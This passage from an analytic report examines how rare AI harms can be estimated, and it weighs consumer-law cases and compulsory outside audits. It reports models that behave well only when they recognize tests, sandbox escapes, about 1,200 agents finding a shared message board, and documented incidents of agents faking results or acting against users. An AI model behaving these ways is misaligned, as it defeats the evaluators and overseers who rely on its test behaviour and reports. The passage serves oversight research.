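| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Thirty failures in 10 million uses would be excellent for a tutor whose failures are arithmetic mistakes, but intolerable for a system whose failures could each kill thousands of people.

Running a million trials is possible, since software can hold conversations day and night, but making them independent is harder. A thousand trials that repeat 25 scenarios are closer to 25 trials than to 1,000 if the model does the same thing each time, and with 25 failure-free trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is around 12 percent. A model that recognizes tests can also weaken the evidence. If it recognized 80 percent of tests and behaved well whenever it did, only 200 of 1,000 failure-free trials would be informative, and the limit would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

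Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is evidence against frequent sabotage, but it can't rule out sabotage that happens once in 100,000 tasks, or only when a model has a realistic chance of getting away with it.

### Evidence about harms too rare to count

Engineers in other fields face the same problem. Nuclear engineers, for example, break a meltdown into steps and test each one rather than wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate. An AI developer can assume that a model will try to escape from its sandbox and have experts check whether it could. Testers can also measure how often the model tries and how often the sandbox fails. If the model tries once in 1,000 tasks and the sandbox fails once in 1,000 tries, escapes should happen once in a million tasks.

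The multiplication works only if the steps fail independently. A model might try to escape mainly when it has found a weakness, in which case the true rate would be much closer to one in 1,000. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board. A calculation that treated each agent as a separate risk would not have accounted for this link between them.

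Near misses are also informative, as they are in aviation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents went unreported, but each incident can show which protections failed. This evidence may become harder to collect. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how advances in AI could weaken people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

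### Workado and the limits of consumer law

Regulators can act when an AI company advertises a specific false figure. Workado claimed that its software could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which had also brought the Evolv case, alleged that independent testing had found only 53 percent accuracy on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The commission said Workado had advertised the detector for all kinds of writing although it had tuned the underlying model for academic text. The final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

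The case resembles the police examples, because a product that works on one kind of material can fail on another. It also shows why consumer law is unlikely to settle most arguments about AI safety. The "98 percent" claim was specific enough to disprove. But a company that says it rates a risk as low is making a judgment, and one that says its model broke out of a weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios is making a true statement about its own test. The commission also usually acts after customers have bought the product, which is tolerable for a text detector but would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

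### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Current rules on outside evaluation mostly require only disclosure or allow exceptions. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, makes large developers report how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a suitable evaluator. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI in August 2026 but did not release it publicly. Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. Their AEF-1 standard requires them to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce says its own policy follows the standard.

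The best argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones let the company decide what outsiders see. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, and a company with more to hide could have refused one. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That is hard if each developer controls the verification. A legal duty to undergo audits would also keep a cooperative company from looking worse than a secretive competitor.

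There are serious arguments against requiring independent audits by law. Few people have the skills to audit an advanced model, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Auditors with broad access could leak trade secrets or dangerous capabilities. The cost would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. Companies that now share information freely with testers might start sharing only what is legally required.

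A compulsory audit can also certify a number of little value. Edgeworth checked SoundThinking's arithmetic, and its audits gave customers a 97 percent figure that counted every unchecked alert as correct. If a law required AI companies to have their published misbehavior rates audited, an auditor could honestly confirm the rates without checking whether the test scenarios resembled real use or whether the model had recognized them as tests.

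These objections are weaker for investigations of serious incidents. Investigators don't need an agreed benchmark, because their task is to find out why something went wrong. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with enough access to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Air crash investigators in the United States don't need an airline's permission to begin, and the airline doesn't choose which days of flight records they read. Routine audits could start with a more modest requirement that companies let qualified outsiders choose some of the tests and publish the results, including the number of trials and the denominator.
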